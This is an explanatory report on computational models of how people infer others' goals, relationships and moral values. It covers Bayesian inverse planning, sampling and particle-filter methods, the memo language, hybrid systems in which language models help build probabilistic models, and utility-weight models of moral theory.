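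The freedom to write anything also makes mistakes easy. If we left out the "infer" on line 1, the weights on line 3 would count directly towards the observer's conclusion. The program would still run, but the probability that Mexican food is worth 6 more would rise from 0.48 to 0.86, because tastes that make the student better off would get extra weight, as if he could choose what to like.

### Enumerating, sampling and filtering

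The simplest way to carry out "infer" is enumeration, which tries every combination of values for the unknowns and gives an exact answer. Evans and colleagues used it after replacing continuous quantities, such as the discount rate, with a grid of values. Five unknowns with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, and a sixth makes a million. Planning must also be computed separately for each combination. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out that the total computation is proportional to the number of goals, the planning allowed per step and the number of steps. This is manageable when the possible goals are three food trucks, but when the goal is to spell an English word with 9 to 11 lettered blocks, there can be 150 to 800 possible words.

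Random sampling avoids listing every possibility. Its simplest form, used in the eye-colour example, discards every run that doesn't match the evidence, so it is slow when the evidence is improbable. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) discusses how to guess someone's goal from a single picture of where she is. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and kept those that passed through her square. It needed over 300,000 journeys per goal, even on a 7-by-7 grid.

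Their method needed about 10. It starts at the observed square and works forwards to the goal and backwards to where she might have come from, so every journey it samples passes through that square. It then adjusts the weights to correct for sampling this way. The idea comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because few of the rays leaving a lamp reach it. The earlier method was therefore slow because of how it chose its samples, not because sampling is slow in general.

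Metropolis–Hastings sampling starts with one guess and repeatedly proposes a change to it, such as a different goal. It always accepts a change that improves the explanation enough, and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse. SIMPLE, the model of agents pushing circles around a room, also starts with plausible guesses and improves them. Such methods become slow when only bad explanations lie between two good ones, because the sampler rarely gets from one good explanation to the other.

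Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, suits behaviour that unfolds over time. It keeps a set of weighted guesses and revises them after each action. For the student, we could start with 100 guesses, 25 for each taste, all with the same weight. When he walks on, we multiply each guess's weight by 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 or 0.95, depending on its taste. If he walks on again the next day, we multiply again. Once a few guesses hold most of the weight, we resample by dropping guesses with low weights and copying those with high weights.

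This method helps when there are too many possibilities to list. With only four tastes it would be pointless, since enumeration is exact and just as quick. The method can fail if the true explanation is never among the guesses, or is dropped because the first few actions favoured a different one. Keeping more guesses reduces this risk, but the method becomes too slow if it needs nearly as many guesses as there are possibilities.

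*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) applies particle filtering to a robot that shares control with a person. Each particle is a guess at the person's goal, and the robot uses the one with the highest weight as its current estimate.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

All these methods still need a planner, and planning can take more computation than the inference itself. Finding the best route to every possible goal before the person has moved is infeasible in a large problem. It is also odd to assume that observers do this, since the people they watch don't plan that far ahead either.

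In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) reduce computation by modelling an agent that plans only a limited amount at a time. The agent searches until it reaches its search budget, which varies at random and averaged 38 states in the main tests. The search favours, with some randomness, states that are easy to reach and appear close to the goal. The agent then heads for a promising state and plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

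The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), is a particle filter in which each guess contains both a goal and a partial plan:

1. Draw an initial set of goals from the prior, with equal weights and no plans. The main tests used ten guesses per possible goal.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether each guess's plan already covers this moment. If it doesn't, extend it with another limited search.
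3. Multiply each guess's weight by the probability of the observation if that guess is right.
4. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, resample.
5. After resampling, try to improve the guesses by switching to a goal near the agent's current position, or by replanning from about the time when the guess stopped matching the behaviour. A Metropolis–Hastings step accepts or rejects each change.

The procedure saves computation because most guesses need no new planning at most steps. The researchers wrote the model in Gen, a probabilistic programming system that lets users design inference procedures like this one.

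They tested it on four problems. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger somewhere. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In Block Words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, the agent attacks up to ten computer servers.

The main baseline was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which calculates a softmax policy for each goal in advance. One version did this by sampling states at random. Another had an unrealistic advantage because it was given the states the agents would later visit. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions, and its average computing time per step.

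| Problem | Goals | States | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

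SIPS easily beats the ordinary version on the three larger problems. But the ordinary version's scores of 33% with three goals and 5% with twenty are what guessing would achieve, so in those cases it had failed to compute a usable policy. Its poor scores there are evidence about how much computation it needs, not about whether softmax choice describes agents badly. When given advance information, it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS on all four problems by this stage, although SIPS did better on three of them after only a quarter of the actions.

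The running times are only roughly comparable, because the two methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages. The number of states each method visited is a fairer measure. In Doors, Keys & Gems, SIPS visited about 2,100 states and the ordinary method visited 250,000.

A supplement to the paper adds a third method, which at every step works out the best way to reach each goal from the current position. It was generally the most accurate method but took up to 30 times as long as SIPS, so the advantage of SIPS in these tests was mainly its speed.

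### Plans that fail

SIPS has a clearer advantage in explaining failures. In one maze, an agent uses its only key on the first of two doors that guard the blue gem and then can't open the second. It should have collected two other keys first. People can see that it was trying to reach the blue gem. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives the red gem the highest probability of being the goal, and its probabilities stop changing once no gem is within reach. The method that completes every plan can't explain a plan that can't succeed, so it goes back to giving all three gems equal probability.

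SIPS infers the blue gem, because an agent that plans only a few moves ahead might well unlock a door that brings it closer without noticing that it will need another key. SIPS also handles backtracking better. A softmax choice model treats walking back for a forgotten key as a series of slips, which are possible whatever the goal. SIPS puts the randomness in the planning instead, so it treats turning round as evidence of a new plan.

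In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal on ten such paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation with their average judgements was 0.89 for SIPS's probabilities and 0.51 for those of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with advance information. This fits the idea that observers expect others to plan only part of the way, but the sample is very small and the researchers designed the paths to show inefficiency or failure.

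The results in the table also come from a version of SIPS without step 5, which is needed to explain highly inefficient and failed plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that step hard to tune and potentially slow, so they left it out of the tests of speed and accuracy. Those tests also used inefficient paths generated by the same kind of planner that SIPS assumes. On paths from five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks, so its accuracy doesn't depend entirely on that match.

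SIPS still needs a list of goals. The 2024 version by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead generates goals as it runs, from the completed parts of the task. If someone stacking lettered blocks to spell a word puts an i on top of "nk", "pink" is an obvious guess. If she then puts a t on the p, inverse planning makes "pink" unlikely, because she would have to take the t off to use the p.

The researchers asked 100 people to guess words from such videos, then measured how far each model's probabilities overlapped with people's guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. The new model scored 0.33 to 0.36, and did best when it kept only two guesses at a time. Enumerating every word scored 0.31, and guessing words without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the planner's settings to match people. Stronger evidence for the new model is that some early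 moves misled both it and people, though they should not mislead exact inference.

### A language for reasoning about minds

Chandra and three of his co-authors on the snapshot work created memo, a language designed for models of people thinking about people. In slightly simplified memo, the student and his observer become:

```
observer: thinks[
    student: chooses(extra in Values, wpp=1),
    student: chooses(action in Actions, wpp=exp(β * utility(action, extra)))
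]
observer: observes_that [student.action == walk_on]
return observer[Pr[student.extra == 6]]
```

Here "wpp" means "with probability proportional to". The first "chooses" gives every taste the same prior probability, and the second is the softmax rule. "Thinks" contains one person's model of another, which may be wrong. Two other words are "knows", which gives someone the true value of something, and "wants", which sets a goal.

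In memo, each choice belongs to a named person, which prevents errors like the missing "infer". In an example from Chandra and colleagues, Zoe picks a bar hoping to avoid Ali. The obvious WebPPL program keeps only the cases in which they go to different bars, so it gives a 0% chance that they meet, as if Zoe could control where Ali goes. In memo, Zoe must choose based on her own beliefs about where Ali will be, and the software reports an error if a program requires one person to read another's mind.

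memo always enumerates, but it turns the calculation into operations on large arrays of numbers, which graphics processors can carry out in parallel. Its developers report programs a third as long and speed-ups of 3,000 times or more, though these are their best cases. A solver for partially observable Markov decision processes, the kind of model behind the food-truck study, takes 15 lines in memo. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* reports that researchers at nine universities use the language.

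However, memo can handle only a finite list of hypotheses. Its documentation suggests truncating an infinite list, for instance by considering only the million shortest programs, and recommends Gen for particle filters. Memo is therefore unsuitable for models like SIPS, which uses a particle filter.

### Is a theory of mind a language?

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person's theory of mind resembles the memo language itself, not any model written in it. The food-truck model includes parking spots and brick walls along with beliefs and desires, so it describes only how people reason about students looking for lunch. People use the same understanding of minds to interpret a chess player, and no single model could cover both cases, just as no single circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism. A language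 can cover both because it supplies the general ideas and leaves the facts of each situation to the programmer.

Chandra and colleagues argue that memo embodies our theory of how minds work through the programs it forbids. This is their reply to the objection that any general programming language could express the same models. WebPPL doesn't embody that theory, they argue, because it allows programs in which people read or control each other's minds.

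They also show that knowledge of minds can be kept separate from other knowledge. By connecting memo to a physics simulator, they reproduced the inference that an agent who jumps is probably clearing a hidden wall. The memo program contains no physics, and the simulator contains no goals. (Language models can write such programs too, which the next section covers.)

If theories of mind are languages, a child's theory could be a smaller language. Three-year-olds who find a pencil in a candy box typically predict that a friend who hasn't looked inside will also expect a pencil. Chandra and colleagues describe a smaller language, "memo-junior", which has "knows" and "wants" but not "thinks" or "observes". It can't express the friend's false belief, and the nearest program it allows gives the same wrong answer as the three-year-olds. It can still represent someone who prefers broccoli to crackers,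 and young children understand such differences in taste before they understand false beliefs.

This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers removed "thinks" on the assumption that three-year-olds can't represent false beliefs. They also note that "knows" appears 87 times in memo's 24 published example models, while "thinks" appears 43 times. They connect this with evidence that people understand knowledge before belief, but the counts reflect how programmers use memo, and children may be quite different.

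Better evidence would come from testing predictions that the proposal wasn't designed to make. If children gain "thinks" as a single new word in their mental language, false beliefs about contents, places and other people's plans should all become easier to understand at about the same time. Adults should also find situations that take a short memo program easier to understand than those that take a long one, even when the longer program would be the shorter one in another language. It would count against the proposal if children mastered false beliefs one topic at a time, or if adults regularly made inferences that memo doesn't allow.

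Some evidence is hard to square with the idea that a theory of mind is a language. Chandra and colleagues cite a study in which the same child, on the same day, seemed to use two or three different theories of mind on different tasks. They compare this to programmers who kept using Python 2 for years after Python 3 came out. The comparison is plausible, but a theory that allows for both sudden and patchy change is hard to refute. The researchers don't claim that memo is the best description of an adult's theory of mind, and they leave open whether it should include attention, pain or personality, for example. For now, comparing proposed languages is easier than testing whether a theory of mind is a language at all.

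### What a reader can inspect

These models are interpretable in that a reader can find an assumption, change it and see how the conclusions change. The program specifies which goals are possible, the penalty for each action, what the person can see, and whether mistakes arise in planning or in acting. SIPS also attaches a plan to each goal, so we can check that it assigns the blue gem a higher probability because of a particular route through the first door.

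Other assumptions appear only as numbers, and it is hard to tell from reading them how much they matter. For example, line 6 of the eight-line program sets the prior probability that Mexican food is worth 6 more at 0.25. If we lower it to 0.1 and give the other three tastes 0.3 each, the most probable value after the student walks on changes from 6 to 4, though neither prior is obviously wrong.

Fitted parameters are even harder to interpret. The researchers set the reliability of choice (β in this report's notation) in the rival to SIPS to 1 when they measured the model's accuracy and to 5 when they compared it with people, because 5 gave results in a range closer to human judgements. A value chosen this way may describe the agent, the observers or an error elsewhere in the model, and we can't tell which from the program.

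A specialised language also hides some assumptions. A memo program is short partly because the software that runs it contains the rules for revising beliefs, so someone who wants to model a person who ignores evidence might not find a line to change. Approximate inference adds further choices, such as how many guesses to keep and how to estimate the distance to a goal.

These details can affect what we conclude about a person's values. For example, Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the walker tempted by donuts preferred the café. That probability would have been higher if the model's prior had made very erratic choices less likely. Anyone can find and change this prior in the model, but deciding what it should be takes evidence about how erratic people are.

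## Using language models to extend the method to everyday situations

In the maze experiments, the researchers listed the alien's possible goals and moves, but nobody supplies such lists in ordinary life. If Alice and Bob buy one burrito and take turns biting it, an observer has to think of what they might have wanted and what else they could have done, such as cutting it in half. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a comparison of methods for recognising people's intentions, describes reliance on hand-written goals as a shared limitation of Bayesian methods because it restricts their use with open-ended instructions in ordinary language.

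Recent systems combine a language model with a probabilistic model. The language model, which has learned from a great deal of writing about everyday life, proposes goals, alternative actions or the code for the probabilistic model. The probabilistic model then calculates how well each possibility explains what the person did. The systems differ mainly in how much of the work the language model does.

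### Translating a description into code

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. The system takes descriptions of a game show in which Alice is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, sometimes behind locked doors. A language model, GPT-3.5, translates the sentences into code for the layout of the course, the rules about keys and Alice's actions. Inverse planning with softmax choice then starts from a prior that favours easy-to-reach trophies and gives the probability that Alice is trying to reach each one.

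In one description, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver one 3 steps south and the bronze one 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south. She has walked past the silver trophy, so people infer that she wants the bronze one, and NIPE produces the same inference. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly, both favoured silver.

Across 18 descriptions, the correlation with people's average ratings was 0.927 for NIPE, 0.658 for GPT-4 alone and 0.100 for GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-3.5 translated the questions well enough for NIPE to use, even though it did poorly at answering them itself. The language models had the most trouble with an unusual rule under which a key opens only doors of a different colour. Under that rule, GPT-4's answers had almost no correlation with people's, and GPT-3.5's had a negative one.

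The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage, though, because they had to answer without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, while the translator saw two or three examples each time. The researchers also excluded 6 of their 46 recruits for disagreeing too often with the majority, which makes the human ratings look more uniform than they were. NIPE still chose among three trophies that the researchers had listed.

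### Proposing goals and building the model

The word-guessing system of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues does not need a list of possible words in advance. It suggests new words as the blocks are stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard the implausible ones. The suggestions come from a small statistical model of which letters tend to follow which, though a large language model could fill the same role.

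Their tests also show that the results depend on good suggestions. The best version tries to complete the tower that the person has just touched. With two guesses at a time, its overlap with people's guesses fell from 0.35 to 0.29 when it tried to complete any promising tower instead. Without inverse planning, the same change reduced the overlap from 0.30 to 0.21, so inverse planning partly made up for the worse suggestions. Even the best version agreed with people less than people agreed with each other (0.44).

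*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process. Given a question about somebody's mind, a language model selects the relevant variables (such as the person's goal, beliefs and observations), proposes possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The system then combines these estimates using the rules of probability. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable or includes earlier time steps. It keeps an addition only if the gain in certainty outweighs a small penalty for complexity.

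In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM estimates the probability that she believes the roses are fresh. Its initial model, which contains only the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes, puts this at 50%. The system then adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so Kavya's choice is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

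Across five benchmarks, AutoToM answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it uses. When the researchers chose the variables by hand, AutoToM answered 83% correctly. On a benchmark with very long descriptions, it scored 75.5% and GPT-4o scored 44.0%. The gap was smaller on the benchmark that includes Kavya's story, where AutoToM scored 86.9% and GPT-4o scored 82.4%. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 86.3% on that benchmark by itself.

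AutoToM departs from inverse planning by having the language model estimate how likely Kavya's action is, instead of using a planner to calculate what she would do. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) keeps a version of the planning step by having a language model predict what a person would do under each candidate goal, then compare the predictions with what the person did. AutoToM's rule for improving its model is risky because it favours changes that make an answer more certain, and a new variable can do that without making the answer more accurate.

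Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, go furthest by having the language model write a new probabilistic program for every situation. The language model first translates the observations and questions into code. It then writes down relevant background knowledge, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which variables depend on which. Finally, it turns all this into a WebPPL program, and a general inference routine computes the answers.

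The researchers tested this on stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. The questions were about athletes' strength, effort and chances of winning, not their values, but the problem of unforeseen details is the same. In the last of three experiments, other participants had added comments to the stories, such as that Ness had taken an energy drink or that Kay had pulled a shoulder muscle. A model written in advance would have no variable for energy drinks, but the new programs included one, for instance to multiply Ness's pulling strength by 1.3.

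Llama 3.1, the language model that wrote the programs, matched people's judgements less well than the programs did when it answered directly, even with step-by-step reasoning. The gap was largest for the stories with added comments. In the biathlon stories, the programs and the direct answers did about equally well, perhaps because the participants didn't know the sport. The researchers noticed that the language model tended to overreact to surprises. After a fast runner's one unexpected loss, it might rate that runner as slower than the winner, despite all the earlier races. A program with explicit priors weighs that loss against the rest of the evidence.

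### Two people and one burrito

In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to actions that people take together, using a model with a fixed structure and a language model to fill in the details. If Alice and Bob share a burrito, a standard inverse planning model would explain this by what they like to eat. Most observers would also conclude that they are a couple or close friends, since colleagues would probably feel awkward biting from the same burrito.

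The model treats a relationship as part of the environment, much like a wall or a long walk. It makes some actions more costly:

utility = reward − effort − discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ.

The reward is how much the pair want the outcome multiplied by how fully the action achieves it. Risk is how far an action exposes two people to each other, whoever they are, for example through saliva. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest, where the discomfort disappears. The number γ sets how quickly the discomfort falls as intimacy rises. At an intimacy of 0.5, half the discomfort remains if γ is 1, and a quarter if γ is 2. Each of the three parts of utility also has a weight, which the researchers fit to people's answers.

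Suppose that the burrito is worth 3 to Alice and Bob, biting from it has a risk of 4, and γ is 1. (These are round numbers for illustration, with the weights included.) They are equally likely to be colleagues, with an intimacy of 0.25, or close friends, with an intimacy of 0.75. Biting then causes a discomfort of 4 × 0.75 = 3 for colleagues and 4 × 0.25 = 1 for friends. Cutting the burrito causes no discomfort, but fetching a knife from the counter costs 1 in effort. Softmax choice with β = 1 gives these probabilities:

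| Action | Utility for colleagues | Probability | Utility for friends | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Cut it in half | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.79 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.47 |
| Take turns biting | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0.11 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.47 |

They take turns biting, so the probability that they are friends rises from 50% to 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.11), or about 81%. If the nearest knife is at another truck and fetching it reduces their utility by 4, the probability rises only to 67%, because colleagues might also decide that the walk wasn't worth it. If they are also very hungry, so that eating the burrito adds 6 to their utility, it rises only to 57%. Hunger makes almost no difference when the knife is on the counter, because it only explains why they bought the burrito, and they could easily have cut it.

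We can use the same calculation to infer people's desires or circumstances. If we know that Alice and Bob are colleagues, their willingness to bite from the same burrito suggests that they really wanted it, or that there was no knife nearby.

Applying the model to a new story requires a list of alternative actions and scores for them. The researchers used Llama 3.3 to produce both. For each story, it generated other things the pair could have done, usually two to four. In separate queries, it scored every action from 0 to 6 for how well the action achieved the goal, how much effort it took and how risky it was.

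The researchers ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants in the United States. Each story ended with the pair sharing in a risky way, sharing in a safer way that usually took more effort, or not sharing. Participants rated their beliefs before and after learning what the pair did. Four experiments used 16 stories about food. The other two used 16 stories about things like lending lip balm, sleeping under one blanket or comparing salaries.

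People's answers changed in the directions the model predicts. They took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, and refusing to share as stronger evidence of indifference when the relationship was close. They took biting from the same food as weaker evidence of closeness when the pair were hungry or a knife was hard to get. The correlations between the model's predictions and people's average changes in belief were 0.991 and 0.987 in the two pairs of food experiments, and 0.988 in the others. These are close to the maximum possible given the variation among participants, which is about 0.997.

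Chen and colleagues compared the full model with two simpler ones. The "vanilla" model has reward and effort but no discomfort, like earlier inverse planning models. The "discomfort-only" model has neither reward nor effort, so it treats risky actions as direct signs of closeness. The table shows how much better the full model predicted participants' answers about stories left out of the fitting, in log-likelihood per participant. Positive numbers favour the full model.

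| Experiment | Participants | What they inferred | Gain over vanilla | Gain over discomfort-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (food) | 481 | Desire | 0.08 | 3.30 |
| 1b (food) | 237 | Desire and effort | 0.34 | 5.74 |
| 2a (food) | 239 | Relationship | 4.48 | 0.08 |
| 2b (food) | 120 | Relationship and effort | 2.57 | 3.11 |
| 3a (other) | 239 | Desire and effort | 0.15 | 4.30 |
| 3b (other) | 238 | Relationship and effort | 2.21 | 1.77 |

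The large gains are unsurprising, because they come from questions about things the simpler model doesn't represent. The vanilla model doesn't include relationships, for example, and the discomfort-only model doesn't include desire. When the simpler model represents everything in the question, the gains are small, between 0.08 and 0.34.

Two of these small gains also depend on a change the researchers made after seeing where the model went wrong. When an action is surprising, the revised model gives more weight to the alternatives that matter most for the question. Under the original plan, the full model had no clear advantage over the vanilla model in experiments 1b and 3a (−0.03 in both). The researchers had also planned to use log-likelihood as their main measure, but used correlation instead.

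They reasonably argue that log-likelihood misses the patterns they care about most. The vanilla model's predictions barely change with the relationship, whereas people's answers clearly do. These patterns are good evidence that observers consider relationships when inferring desire, but the evidence for this particular formula's numerical advantage is weaker.

The correlations of 0.99 also describe averages over 16 stories, not individuals. The pair's action and the details the researchers varied explain 21% to 48% of the variation in individual answers, depending on the question. The model doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, because it raises the likelihood to a power the researchers fit to the data. In the burrito example, the evidence favours friends by about 4.4 to 1, and a power of 2 would make that about 19 to 1. The fitted powers ranged from 0.84 to 27, so the model is better at explaining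 which actions are stronger evidence than at explaining how far people should change their minds.

The formula also carries over to new topics, which is a better sign. Chen and colleagues took the weights and γ from the food experiments and applied them to the stories about blankets and salaries, refitting only the settings that describe the observer. The correlation was 0.977, nearly as high as with weights fitted to those stories.

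The model treats Alice and Bob as a single planner with a single level of desire, so it can't represent Bob reluctantly going along with something Alice wants. That limitation would matter for inferring what Bob values. The risk scores also may not apply in other countries, because the researchers told the language model to answer as a regular adult from the United States. Greeting a new acquaintance with a kiss on the cheek, for example, is ordinary in some countries and forward in others.

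### Language models on their own

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a language model could make these judgements by itself, because they wanted to compare theories of how people reason. The studies that did test this mostly used language models that now have much more capable successors. Their results suggest that the gap can close quickly. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on the game-show questions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro almost matched AutoToM on short stories like Kavya's.

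The most recent comparison is *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, June 2026), which tested systems in a grid world and a simulated household. The systems had to answer questions about what someone was trying to do, and to help that person. Language models alone weren't accurate enough. Hybrids that ran inverse planning with a language model's help were more accurate, but they were slow and needed a lot of computation. A small language model trained with the paper's own method was faster and more accurate than the hybrids.

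That method uses inverse planning to train a language model. The model is given someone's actions, lists several possible goals and assigns each a probability. A planner, or in the household tests a second language model, works out how likely the actions would be under each goal. Suppose two goals were equally likely beforehand, and the actions are 60% likely under one and 20% likely under the other. The model being trained gets the highest reward for assigning the goals probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, as Bayes' rule would. After training, it produces such answers in a single step, without a planner. The training doesn't require data on what people actually wanted. *Who Knows What* (October 2026) describes this kind of training as a newer direction alongside systems like AutoToM.

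The hybrids therefore remained more accurate than plain language models into 2026, at least in some tests, but the trained model has overtaken them. It is less clear how the hybrids compare with the strongest language models of late 2026. Wong and colleagues expect better reasoning models to do better on their sports stories, but also to write better programs, which would improve the hybrids too.

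The answer may also depend on what the model is for. NIPE and the sports programs were built to match people's judgements, while AutoToM was built to answer questions correctly. A language model that answers more accurately could be a worse model of how people think. A reader can also see which alternatives a hybrid compared and how it scored them, but not how the language model produced those scores.

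### When the language model leaves something out

Even when the arithmetic is exact, Bayes' rule can compare only the possibilities it is given. Suppose the language model omits the option of cutting the burrito in half, leaving only biting it and buying nothing. The probability of biting is then 0.50 for colleagues and 0.88 for friends, and the probability that Alice and Bob are friends is 64% instead of 81%.

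A check for surprising behaviour wouldn't catch this mistake, because leaving out the knife makes their behaviour look more ordinary than it was. The model gives biting an average probability of 29% when the knife is on the list and 69% when it isn't.

Leaving a possible explanation out of a model can cause worse errors than leaving out a possible action. For example, if Alice and Bob are strangers filming an advert for the food truck, a model that explains behaviour only by desire, effort and intimacy will probably infer that they are friends.

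The language model's scores can be wrong too. If it rates the risk of biting at 2 instead of 4, the probability that they are friends falls to 63%. A consistent error can be harder to spot than an occasional one. If the language model halved every risk score, the researchers' fitting procedure could double the weight on discomfort and leave the predictions unchanged, so a good fit doesn't show that the scores are right.

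Researchers use several checks, which catch different errors:

- **Testing the code.** NIPE rejects translations that fail tests of validity. The system of Wong and colleagues accepts the first program that runs, but a program can run and still be wrong. Some ignored the fact that a pulled shoulder affects later matches, until the researchers supplied code for reasoning about before and after.
- **Repeating the request.** Chen and colleagues generated alternatives 20 times for each version of each story and included the variation in their predictions. These were mostly stable, but less so for questions about effort, such as whether there was a knife nearby. Repetition reveals random omissions, but not an alternative that the language model misses every time.
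- **Holding out stories.** They fitted the model to 15 stories and predicted the sixteenth, in turn. This guards against weights that suit only the stories used to set them. It doesn't guard against a mistake that the language model makes in all 16.
- **Checking the scores against the design.** They confirmed that the language model gave higher effort scores when the story put the knife further away. This shows that the scores move in the right direction, but not that they are the right size.

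Another safeguard is to keep adding possibilities, as the word-guessing system does after every move. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), a language model adds goals and removes unlikely ones as the person talks. This suits situations where the person is available to talk. Alice, for example, could mention the advert.

In the burrito example, the most direct check would be to ask people what else Alice and Bob could have done, then compare their lists and scores with the language model's. Chen and colleagues did not do this because all their models used the same lists, and they cite earlier studies that validated similar components. That is enough for comparing the models with one another, but anyone who wanted to know whether Alice and Bob really were friends would also need to know whether the lists were good.

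## Modelling judgements of right and wrong

Judging how Alice and Bob treat each other takes more than working out that they are close friends. Suppose Bob finishes the burrito while Alice is paying for it. Whether that was wrong may depend on how much he cared about her hunger compared with his own, whether he meant to leave her without lunch, and whether she would have agreed if he had asked.

Models of how people judge right and wrong keep much of inverse planning. They still use softmax choice, and use Bayes' rule to infer what a person values from their behaviour. But the person's utility now has to include other people's welfare, and the model also needs a standard to judge the person against.

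### How much other people count

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, represent a person's moral theory as a set of weights on people's welfare. For somebody who cares about others,

utility = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ αⱼ × welfare of person j.

The number γ sets how much other people count overall to the agent, and αⱼ sets how much person j counts. If γ is 0, the agent is completely selfish. The researchers call this a recursive utility calculation, because one person's utility function contains other people's. "Welfare" can include knowledge and liberty as well as pleasure.

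A person can't learn a separate α for everyone she might meet, so the model derives each α from six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (particular people she cooperates with) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community). Suppose she puts a weight of 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on her in-group and 0.05 on all people. A cousin in her in-group then gets an α of 0.45, the sum of the three weights, and a stranger outside the group gets 0.05. A further term, φ, covers personal feelings that the principles don't explain.

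An observer can infer these weights from choices. Suppose Dana pays a cost of 2 to give a stranger a benefit of 6. The next day she refuses to pay 4 to give another stranger the same benefit. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can count her own welfare as 1 and consider three possible weights on a stranger's. The utility of helping is then 6 times the weight, minus the cost. With β = 1 and equal priors, the results are:

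| Weight on a stranger | Chance of helping at a cost of 2 | Posterior after she helps | Chance of refusing at a cost of 4 | Posterior after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Her first choice raises the average estimate of the weight from 0.5 to 0.74, and her second brings it back to 0.5. The observer has still learned something, because the probability that the weight is 0.5 has risen from 33% to 70%. The two strangers can be different people because the weight belongs to a principle, not a person.

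This shows what Dana values, which may differ from what she thinks is right. She might believe she ought to have helped the second stranger too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the same weights to generate both choices and moral judgements, so their model would treat a lapse like this as her considered view. The simple model of the smoker who wants to quit has the same problem.

Observers can learn faster by using what they know about groups. In the model, each person's weights vary around an average for their group, and the learner infers the individual weights and the group average together, using hierarchical Bayesian inference. Suppose people in Dana's town give strangers an average weight of 0.3, but her own choices suggest 0.9. If the two pieces of evidence are equally precise, the best estimate for Dana is halfway between them, at 0.6. For a neighbour whose choices the learner has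 never seen, the best estimate is 0.3.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw up to 2,000 choices, mostly by relatives and members of its own group. It soon estimated their weights accurately, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. It also had to infer who had reciprocal relationships with whom. It quickly identified the members of the cooperative community but was slower and less accurate at finding ties between pairs, which were rare.

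### How a learner revises its own values

A child who has worked out what the people around her value must still settle on her own values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that two pressures influence how she does this.

Under external alignment, a person moves her weights towards those of the people she values. The model penalises the squared difference between her weights and each person's, multiplied by how much she values that person, so her best weight is a weighted average of theirs. Suppose her father puts a weight of 0.1 on all people and a teacher puts 0.5 on them. If she values her father three times as much as the teacher, her weight becomes (3 × 0.1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.2. Her new weights may lead her to value more people, whose weights then enter the average.

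Averaging can only spread existing values, but internal alignment can create new ones by reducing the gap between how much a learner values someone and how much her principles imply she should. In the paper's example, a father with homophobic views discovers that his child is gay. He can resolve the conflict by putting less weight on his in-group and more on people in general, which also changes how he values gay people he has never met. The researchers acknowledge that he might instead make an exception for his child, or love the child less.

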